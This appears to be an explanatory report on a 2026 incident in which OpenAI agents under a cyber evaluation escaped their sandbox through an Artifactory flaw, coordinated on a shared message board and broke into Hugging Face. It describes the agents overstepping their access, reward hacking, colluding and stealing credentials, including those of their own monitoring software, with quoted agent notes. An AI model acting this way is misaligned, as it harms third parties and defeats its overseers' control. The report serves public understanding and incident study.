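# Sam Altman's "complete mistake" remark and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

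## Who and what is involved?

On 18 November 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, called a cyberattack that his company's software had carried out in July "a complete mistake". He was on stage with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, a business conference in New York. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes Altman as asking in the same session for "more caution, not less caution" in the race between AI companies.

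The remark drew notice because California had sued OpenAI over the attack two days before. Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* reports that the state filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court under a law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That may be consistent with Altman's "complete mistake", since a company can make a mistake it should have foreseen. But his words suggest a slip, while the state argues that OpenAI had every reason to expect what happened.

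In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its AI models could break into computer systems. Programs running on those models got out of the closed-off test computers, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. OpenAI published its own technical account on 26 August 2026, which said the programs were trying to solve the test's problems and described their actions as an unintended by-product of the test.

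### The two companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The chatbot runs on a model, a very large mathematical function that OpenAI has trained on text and other data to produce useful answers, computer code and plans. The company keeps its leading models closed, which means customers send requests over the internet to models running on OpenAI's machines and get back only the answers. California's suit names as defendants OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business that the nonprofit controls.

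Hugging Face, a New York company smaller than OpenAI, runs a website where anyone can publish or download models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, and his co-founders have long argued for open-source AI, meaning models whose main components anyone may examine, change and build on.

Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than most developers can spend, so they usually adapt a model that someone else has trained and published. Many look first on Hugging Face. A programmer writes the name of a model into a few lines of code, and the code downloads the files from Hugging Face's servers. University groups, start-ups and large firms therefore rely on one company's computers for part of their work, much as other programmers rely on GitHub, the best-known site for sharing code. An intruder with enough control over such a site could read the private material that customers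 store there or, in principle, alter files that many others go on to use.

Much of this traffic is automated, so Hugging Face lets its users create access tokens, strings of characters that programs use in place of a password. Anyone who has a token can use all the permissions its owner gave it. People sometimes publish their tokens by accident in code or datasets, and OpenAI's agents found and used several such tokens in July.

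Researchers also use the site to publish the problem sets they test AI models with, sometimes including the answers. This material drew the agents to Hugging Face, though it was not the only outside service they broke into. In its first statement on the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test they were working on.

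### Agents

An agent is an AI model with tools and a task, which takes many steps without a person approving each one, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. Suppose a woman asks an agent to move her dentist's appointment to next week. The agent checks her calendar and the clinic's booking page, and finds a free hour on Thursday, when she has a meeting. It writes to her colleagues to shift the meeting, books the hour, and reports that the job is done. She didn't ask it to contact her colleagues, and she might have preferred to decide that for herself.

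The model behind an agent produces a command as text. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness, runs the command on a computer and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next command. This loop can repeat thousands of times. One model can also drive many agents at the same time, each with its own task.

The California Attorney General counts hundreds of agents in the July attack, but they ran on only two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to customers. The other was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the August report, calls the prototype Internal Model 1 and attributes the main part of the break-in to agents running on it. OpenAI builds some agents that share work with one another, but in most of its training and testing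 it intends each agent to work alone.

### Why a laboratory tests its models as attackers

A cyber evaluation is a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in computer systems. AI companies run these tests to learn what a model can do before they release it. A model that can find a flaw for a bank's security staff can find the same flaw for a thief, and the company has much less control over who uses the model after release. If the model is bad at hacking, light precautions are enough. If it can work its way through a well-defended network unaided, the company may build stronger filters, limit who can use the model, or hold it back. OpenAI says in the August report that it runs the evaluations to measure a model's underlying abilities and design safeguards that fit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also examined GPT-5.6 Sol.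 In July, OpenAI cited the institute's results as a sign that such models can increasingly sustain long, multi-step cyber operations.

The evaluation behind the July attack is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a short secret text, the "flag". The format comes from contests between human hackers, and it makes grading easy because an agent that has not broken in should have no way of knowing the flag. The tasks are very hard, and OpenAI concedes that some may have no known solution.

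Customers never get a model in the form used for such tests. A released model is trained to refuse harmful requests and has filters that catch what the training misses. Some of these filters are classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block those that show signs of, say, an attempted break-in. For the July tests, OpenAI ran its models with fewer refusals and without the classifiers. According to the August report, the models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses for its released products.

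A laboratory that wants to know the worst a model could do tests it without safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack anything will score close to zero even if it is capable of attacking. Safeguards sometimes fail. Users find wordings that get past a refusal, and a thief who copied the model could remove its protections altogether. OpenAI says it is estimating "maximal cyber capabilities".

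The drawback is that the laboratory is now running a model with strong attack skills and weak inhibitions on its own machines, under instructions to attack something. Safety then depends on the model's containment and on the people and programs monitoring it. California's lawyers object to this combination, accusing OpenAI of having run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without proper oversight.

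A test environment, or sandbox, is a set of computers where a laboratory tries out a model and which it intends to cut off from the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in a data centre. They carry out a model's commands, which can range from editing a slide presentation to running an attack program, while limiting what the code can do and whether it can affect anything outside. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the set-up was a little like telling a student to do bad things to see how bad he could be, then locking the room for the weekend and coming back to find him gone.

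The agents had no internet connection of their own, but OpenAI deliberately gave them access to a program that had one. Software work constantly calls for packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers normally download from public collections. To let the agents install packages, OpenAI ran Artifactory, a service made by the company JFrog that fetched and stored them on the agents' behalf. OpenAI judged this arrangement secure enough at the time, and in its July statement still described the environment as "highly isolated".

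### Zero-days, misalignment and traces

The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* defines it as an unknown security flaw that someone can exploit without the software's owner knowing. Makers routinely fix known flaws by issuing a patch for users to install, but a zero-day has no patch yet, so defenders can only rely on other barriers or on somebody noticing odd behaviour. Finding a zero-day usually takes a skilled person a lot of time, which is why a model that finds them by itself is both valuable and alarming. OpenAI's agents found further zero-days in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI has since reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog.

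Researchers use "misalignment" to mean that a model acts against the instructions or the intentions of the people who run it. A model can follow its instructions and still act against those intentions. The agent that moved the dentist's appointment broke no instruction when it wrote to the woman's colleagues, but it may well have gone against her wishes. The word doesn't imply malice. Philip Torr, a professor of engineering science at Oxford, told Scientific American that the model behind the July attack "was just doing what it was optimized to do", and blamed badly specified goals. OpenAI's August summary includes an old example of this problem from a boat-racing video game. Researchers had trained a program to score points, expecting it to learn to win races. Instead, it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking,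 which means getting the reward without doing the job the reward was meant to encourage.

OpenAI calls its agents' actions in July misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Some outsiders distrust the language used to describe the event, especially talk of an AI "going rogue". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer that such language deflects some of the criticism from the company, since people had decided to switch the safeguards off. Somebody at OpenAI did choose the test conditions, so the objection has force, but the concept of misalignment is still useful because the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

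Most of what is known about how the agents came to act as they did comes from traces. A trace records the task an agent was given, every command it ran, every result, and usually the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Hugging Face's own logs can show that an intruder ran a certain command at a certain minute, while the trace can show what the model had written just before. In July, one agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face that "This is arguably unauthorized", and a few words later, "Yet goal solution."

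Such notes are good but not conclusive evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not contain everything that shaped its next step. They are very long, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to search them for signs of trouble. The notes belong to OpenAI, and the public has seen only a selection of them. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour and published their own findings on the same day as the August report.

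### The main dates

The events below all fall in 2026, and the July dates follow OpenAI's chronology.

- **8 July:** Agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation reach the internet.
- **11–13 July:** The agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own agents and informs Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI makes its part in the attack public.
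- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes the August report.
- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI.
- **18 November:** Altman calls the incident "a complete mistake".

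## What did Altman say about the incident, in November and before?

Altman and Brockman spoke together at DealBook on the morning of Wednesday 18 November, and much of their conversation was about other companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen’*, reports that they discussed Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia six days earlier. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI earlier in the year, and OpenAI's models run on its chips. Altman also said that OpenAI would go public at some point, as Anthropic, its closest rival, was about to do. Katz quotes him as answering "I don't know" when asked whether Anthropic's way of developing AI was safe. He added that a race between companies "in the fog of war" was bad.

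The best available account of what Altman said about Hugging Face is a Chinese-language report on OpenAI, which the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media compiled from foreign coverage and published the next day. According to the report, Altman said that he and his colleagues wished the incident had never happened, but that the only way they knew to make the technology safe was to face reality. He also said that OpenAI couldn't please everyone and would keep to its strategy of releasing models gradually, on condition that people stayed fully in control.

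"Face reality" is translated back from Chinese, so Altman's original English may have meant something slightly different. He was probably talking about contact with the real world, since Sun Media introduces the sentence with his argument that developers can find hidden dangers only by trying models out there. If so, the sentence begins with regret but ends by defending OpenAI's method. In both Chinese and English, the expression usually means accepting unwelcome facts, which would instead make the sentence a kind of confession.

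The words "a complete mistake" have not been traced to any transcript, recording or press report of the session. The question that prompted them and the sentences around them are also missing, as are any questions he was asked about California's lawsuit, then two days old. The phrase is therefore best treated as attributed to Altman, with its exact wording and context unconfirmed. It fits the regret in the Taiwanese account, and it would not have been his first admission of a mistake.

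### July: "unprecedented" and "significant"

OpenAI first described the attack in terms of its scale and novelty. In its 21 July statement, the company called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026), an Associated Press story, brought the phrase to a wide audience the next day. "Incident" is the standard computer security term for anything from a lost laptop to a national emergency, and it does not indicate whether anyone was at fault.

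On 24 July, Brockman called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI was still investigating, so he may not have wanted to say more about causes. But the remark draws attention to the general state of the industry and away from the people who had set up the test.

Altman was in contact with American lawmakers around the same time about OpenAI's coming models and possible rules for AI. Kanchwala, in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, reports that Altman called the security incident "significant". The headline quotes his answer when asked whether OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems too. He gave that answer within days of the disclosure, while the investigation was still under way.

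Altman's clearest early admission came in late July. IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story from 28 July, states that he acknowledged OpenAI had made a mistake. Unlike "incident", this wording puts the fault with the company. But the summary paraphrases Altman rather than quoting him, and Chinese nouns don't mark singular and plural, so he could have admitted one mistake or several. The summary doesn't identify the mistake.

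Altman's quoted remarks in the same summary are about what the attack meant for everybody else. He said that anyone who felt no fear or awe at it was not yet taking the matter seriously enough, and that losing control of an AI system was no longer purely a theoretical worry. He also said it would be frightening for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, and that if more people had access to capable AI, more of them could build defences. Brockman had called for "democratizing" access to powerful AI a few days before. Both men were drawing a lesson for the industry from an event at their own company, and that lesson favoured wide distribution of products like theirs. The lesson may still be right, but it does little to explain what OpenAI had done badly.

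According to the same summary, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish all the traces and logs the agents had left, so that researchers could work out what had happened. He also asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to defend the Hugging Face community.

Altman also began to argue that AI companies might have to pace their work. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development*, presents this as a reversal forced by the attack, noting that in 2023 Altman dismissed a public letter calling for a halt. "Reversal" may be too strong, since Kanchwala describes Altman as favouring pacing over slowing down. This suggests that he wanted to adjust the timing of new models and had not come to agree with the letter.

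### August to October: missteps, accidents and further cases

In late August, Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company." He explained in his next sentence that he meant the direction of OpenAI's products and its research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, where he said the company had fallen behind. The remark could be mistaken for an admission about the attack because ThePrint, an Indian news site, summarised the interview in an article that also listed the hacking of Hugging Face among OpenAI's recent troubles.

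By early September he was speaking more gravely. In an Axios interview, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he predicted that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and said of the industry that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected companies such as OpenAI to have to slow their releases until their controls caught up with what the models could do. This implied that the controls were behind, and it was the closest he came in these months to describing a general fault in how AI companies had been working. He did not identify any decision at OpenAI as wrong.

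Later that month Altman spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) reports him as saying that accidents with AI are going to happen and that companies need to get better at reporting them. He suggested public reporting mechanisms modelled on those of aviation. Flying became very safe partly because airlines and investigators share what they learn from crashes and near misses. Investigators look for causes such as a worn part, an unclear instruction or a tired crew, and they often find that somebody could have acted differently. Someone who takes aviation as the model can therefore call the July attack an accident and still expect an inquiry to find errors.

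In early October Altman told an interviewer that the world would have to accept some "bad things" being done with AI in return for its benefits. He made an exception for "catastrophic risks", which he said nobody should accept (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). "Bad things" covers deliberate misuse by people, so he may not have been commenting on the July attack.

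His promise of further disclosures was much more directly connected to the incident. He said OpenAI would make public more cases of its models acting without permission, but none as severe as those already known (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). In July he had allowed that there could be other victims, and now he was confirming that there were other incidents. His assurance about their severity rested on OpenAI's knowledge of its own records, which outsiders couldn't check at the time. The confirmation also changed what "mistake" could plausibly refer to. In July, listeners would have taken a mistake at OpenAI to mean one bad week. By November they knew of a series of cases, and Altman was still speaking of Hugging Face as a separate event.

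### Two days before DealBook

On Monday 16 November, the day California filed its suit, Altman spoke at another event, the news organisation Semafor's Silicon Valley and the World conference in Menlo Park, California. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes a photograph of him speaking there.

Coverage of Altman's remarks focused mostly on Huang's resignation. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman didn't know enough to judge whether Huang should return to Nvidia. Technopolis News' *Sam Altman says AI industry will be 'fine' without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the conversation also covered public resistance to data centres and recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could repeatedly help to build better ones. The coverage doesn't mention him discussing the attack or the lawsuit.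 The DealBook session is therefore the first time after the filing that he is reported to have discussed Hugging Face.

### What "mistake" could mean

Altman's phrase "complete mistake" could mean a technical error, like one in a calculation, a bad decision, like marrying the wrong person, or something nobody decided to do, like taking someone else's coat by accident. Each meaning implies something different about OpenAI.

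Altman may have meant an engineering error. If so, OpenAI's staff were right to aim for a sealed test environment but wrongly believed their equipment provided one, because they didn't know about the flaw in Artifactory. The remedy would be better equipment, and careful firms make this kind of mistake too. OpenAI's July description of the environment as "highly isolated" fits this reading well. Altman's words at DealBook don't particularly point to it, since he spoke of regret and contact with reality, which have nothing to do with the design of a test.

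An error of judgment, in which someone knows enough about a danger to act but decides wrongly, would be a more serious admission. The August report may describe such a decision. Constantin (2026) relates in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping from their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. If Altman meant this, he was conceding that people at his company had chosen badly, and better software alone would not fix the problem. OpenAI would also need to change who can stop a test and what obliges them to do so. His reported admission in July is consistent with this reading because it assigns the mistake to OpenAI. His expectation in September that releases would have to wait for controls is also consistent with it, though the connection is weaker.

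The DealBook account gives it less support. People who think they made a bad decision usually say what they would now do differently, but Altman reportedly said that OpenAI would carry on with its strategy. However, that strategy concerns the release of models to the public, while the attack came out of an internal test. He could consistently believe that gradual release is right and that the July test was badly run, but he isn't on record as saying the latter in November.

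The remaining sense of "mistake" is an accident that nobody chose, as when someone takes the wrong coat. "Complete" would then mean "entirely", and Altman would be saying that the attack was wholly unintended and that no one at OpenAI had wanted its agents anywhere near Hugging Face. If he meant an engineering error or an error of judgment, "complete" would mean something like "very bad", and he would be harshly criticising his own company. The Taiwanese account favours the milder sense. In it, Altman wishes the event had never happened, which is how people speak of something that befell them. He then defends learning from the real world, which treats such events as an accepted consequence of learning that way. He had made the same argument at Dreamforce in September, when he called accidents unavoidable and asked for better reporting of them.

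The support is modest because regret fits all three senses and the sentences nearest to the phrase are missing. Their grammar alone could show which sense Altman meant. "It was a complete mistake" describes an event, and a speaker can say it even if no one did anything wrong. "We made a complete mistake" would have been an admission by Altman about OpenAI's conduct, over which California had just sued the company.

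## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

Over a weekend in July and the Monday after it, OpenAI's agents took over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, opened five customer datasets and copied some of the company's source code. Hugging Face published a short notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a much longer report on 27 July. OpenAI issued its first statement on 21 July and its August report five weeks later. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and a record recovered from an outside computer the agents had used, while OpenAI had the agents' traces. Neither company is neutral, but they agree on most of what happened.

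The closest thing to an outside view is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a METR and Redwood Research assessment by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, with access to about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts of the agents involved are therefore good estimates rather than exact figures.

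### The dates

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Accounts that date the attack from 9 July include the two days the agents spent setting up a base on someone else's computer and looking for a way in. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the company's longer report, in which investigators list about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July.

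Hugging Face did not make this distinction clear at first but later corrected its account. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the corrected version gives about four and a half days for the whole campaign and about two and a half for the time inside Hugging Face. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, used the longer figure in a television interview on 2 August (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

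Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) also separates the attempted breakout from the intrusion at Hugging Face. Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that an agent had tried to break out of OpenAI's test environment around 9 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intrusion there lasted from 11 to 13 July.

According to OpenAI's August report, the first escape happened a day earlier than Reuters' sources said. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 universal time (UTC) on 8 July. Both companies use UTC in their timelines, which is seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer. Another agent gained internet access by a different route late on 9 July, after taking control of the machine that hosted its sandbox. Reuters' sources may have been referring to that incident.

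### The first break-in, at OpenAI

The agents breached OpenAI's own systems before they attacked Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over Artifactory, the service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the notes of an agent that had just found out how much an ordinary account could do: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" Over the following week, agents ran their own commands on the service and used it to pass results and credentials to one another. They overloaded the service, and it stopped responding late on 4 July.

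The outage made OpenAI's staff look more closely, and on 5 July they found an administrator-level break-in, including a user account the agents had created. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt copy running by early 6 July. That day they reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, and on 7 July they let the cyber evaluations resume.

The repair closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and for almost two days it seemed to work. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July and a successful one just after midnight on 8 July.

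### The message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks that week, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in the rebuilt Artifactory. By evening they had started what became their main message board, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. "OH MY GOD!" one of them wrote in its working notes. "There is a shared message board".

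Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They were a small minority of all the agents running, and most had received tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They worked together on ways to get a passing mark anyway.

One agent, which took the name PHASEONE with a suffix, handed out jobs to hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents sent the rest, so PHASEONE was more of an organiser than a commander. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had at some point worked on something that traced back to PHASEONE.

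The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these shared projects. Both companies first thought the agents were looking for the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were taking part, nearly all those using the board at the time, and about 60 per cent of the messages and files on it concerned the attack.

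Some of the agents counted as "taking part" broke into Hugging Face's computers. Others, according to OpenAI, only downloaded and decoded what the first group had taken. The figure of 700 includes both groups, so fewer than 700 agents may have accessed Hugging Face's machines directly.

### From an outside computer into Hugging Face

On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had made available on the internet. An unknown outsider had set it up to run CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks related to ExploitGym. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one customer's assets. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

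Hugging Face's investigators say the agents first ran a command with full control of this machine at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the equivalent step to 11:34. The discrepancy doesn't affect later events. With control of the machine, the agents had a base outside OpenAI for sending commands and storing tools.

The agents also used other people's accounts. In a 28 July update, OpenAI said the attack involved four accounts, each on a different outside service. The agents relayed traffic through one and stored data in another. They only read from the other two, which were not used to compromise Hugging Face.

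The agents were less active on Friday 10 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian technology firm noze's summary of the longer report, lists 1,135 recovered actions for that day, down from 3,779 the day before. But one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for the others to use.

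The agents got in at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when one of them obtained confidential settings and credentials from a production computer that processes datasets uploaded by users. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. For the next eleven hours, the agents could read material from such computers but not run anything on them. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one.

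By nine that evening the agents had keys to Hugging Face's private source code, internal network and staff messaging system. At 22:43, according to noze, one stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. Somebody at Hugging Face had given a shared account far more power than it needed, probably without noticing. OpenAI estimates the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions from that Saturday, 44 per cent of the total.

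A skilled human intruder could have found the same weaknesses, but more slowly. Bloomberg, as cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, reported that a person would have needed weeks to do what the agents did in hours. Hugging Face made a similar point in the longer report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026): "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". For example, a company might leave an error like the over-powerful account in place for years, but the agents found it within a day of getting in.

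The unreleased model did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also broke in but did less. One repeated the attack on a different production machine and got temporary credentials from it, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go further. Another copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models.

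Early on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped. Two batches that OpenAI had started at different times ended at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The remaining agents continued, collecting passwords for Hugging Face's production databases and dozens of keys to outside services, and downloading a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file. Just before 11 p.m., they connected their outside computer to Hugging Face's private network, which gave them a path to 181 of the company's devices.

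In the first hour of Monday, the agents used that connection to download source code from four private repositories, by OpenAI's count. A repository stores a program's code and its history. An agent also altered one private repository and submitted a draft change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody accepted the change. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access that day, and the last action its investigators recovered is from 14:14.

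### The damage

The most quoted measure of the harm is the five customer datasets that the agents accessed. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says these were the only customer content accessed, and that their names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The company had first treated the files as answer keys, but softened this on 30 July. OpenAI's July statement says the agents were seeking test solutions in Hugging Face's production database. That was a plausible place to look, but Hugging Face does not confirm that every file was a real answer.

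The number five understates how far the agents got. They ran code on 41 of the computers that process datasets and had complete control of at least one server. They read an internal database and records of users' searches. Citing Hugging Face's findings, Dubach adds that the company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one item that contained 136 keys.

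The agents had permission to write to some of Hugging Face's code, which created a real risk of the worst outcome, a change to the models or packages that other people download from the site. Hugging Face checked its published software against the expected versions and found it unaltered. It also found no sign that the agents had changed the internal database or copied it in bulk.

These results are reassuring, but as Dubach points out, they cover only the machines and logs that Hugging Face reviewed. They also come from the company, which had an interest in calming its customers. OpenAI's later account supports them on the main point, since the one code change it describes never went into use.

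Some private material was public for a time. The agents often used public pages on Hugging Face to leave things for one another. One of them downloaded a private archive of CyberGym tasks, encrypted it and uploaded it in five pieces to a public dataset. The rows that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied also went into a public dataset.

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials, and then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It advised users to change their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It spent staff time on the response and also paid outside forensic specialists.

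### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI. It runs a language model over its security alerts to separate real warnings from the daily noise, and in the notice of 16 July the company credited this system with connecting the signals that exposed the attack. But according to noze's account of the longer report, several layers of the company's defences produced warnings during the attack, and nobody raised their priority or put them together in time.

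Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. The agents did most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday, and the repairs Hugging Face listed on 16 July included an alarm that reaches a staff member within minutes "any day of the week". That suggests Hugging Face lost some time because of the weekend.

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from the computer at Modal. The logs let them reconstruct what the agents had done before 11 July, which had left few traces in Hugging Face's own systems. They matched the commands against their platform's records and counted about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. The real number is probably higher, because the total covers only the actions they could recover. The total also includes the two days of preparation, so not all of these actions took place inside Hugging Face.

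Hugging Face wanted language models to do most of the reading, and first tried leading commercial models over the internet. They refused because analysing an attack requires submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In its longer report, Hugging Face named two of the models, Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It used a compressed version prepared by Nvidia, which Delangue described on CBS as "the American version of a Chinese model". No outside provider's filter could block the work, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

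The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the secrets investigators eventually identified. The investigators used GLM-5.2 to decode most of the disguised material. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

Delangue has used this episode to argue for open models in general, telling CBS that his company could not have defended itself with a commercial service. His company's business depends on open models, so he has a stake in the argument. But the refusals did happen, and they left Hugging Face worse equipped than the attacking agents, whose models OpenAI had set to refuse less. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need one. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial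 models.

AI companies could also solve the problem by relaxing the safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI has such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. This may well work for a firm that has already joined, but one that has to apply after discovering an intruder would still be better off with a model of its own.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face had contained the attack, told the FBI and published its notice before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Delangue said on CBS that Hugging Face was obliged to report such an attack to the authorities. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. Its staff suggested a commercial model with broken safeguards or an open-weight model with none, but did not mention an AI laboratory's internal test.

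The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. As late as 20 July, the public knew the attacker only as an unidentified AI system (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026).

By then OpenAI was dealing with another break-in to its own systems. On 19 July, agents in its test environment gained control of part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the software that monitored the agents. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. They regained administrator rights over Artifactory with material that earlier agents left during the July attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents solved one of the test's tasks in the intended way at 17:34. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

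The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. Staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew its intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* confirms that Hugging Face learned only that week who had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

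Reuters' sources gave a slightly different order of events. In the Reuters story published by CTech, two people said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after reading Hugging Face's notice. Engadget, also drawing on Reuters, reported that staff found evidence of the escape in OpenAI's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Both accounts fit the August report if those staff first noticed that agents had escaped and worked out a day later where they had been.

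In all of these versions, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack about twelve days after they first reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face had removed them from its systems. OpenAI's security team discovered the activity of 19 July itself, but learned about the attack on Hugging Face by comparing findings with the company. OpenAI's July statement gives a more favorable impression by saying that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally."

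## Why did it happen, and whose mistake was it?

Three things combined to cause the July attack. The models had learned in training to look for ways round a task they could not do, OpenAI ran them behind weak barriers with too little supervision, and its staff saw similar behaviour several times from late May onwards without stopping it. OpenAI accepts all of this in some form. The argument is over which cause mattered most, and so whether to blame the software, the test set-up or the people in charge.

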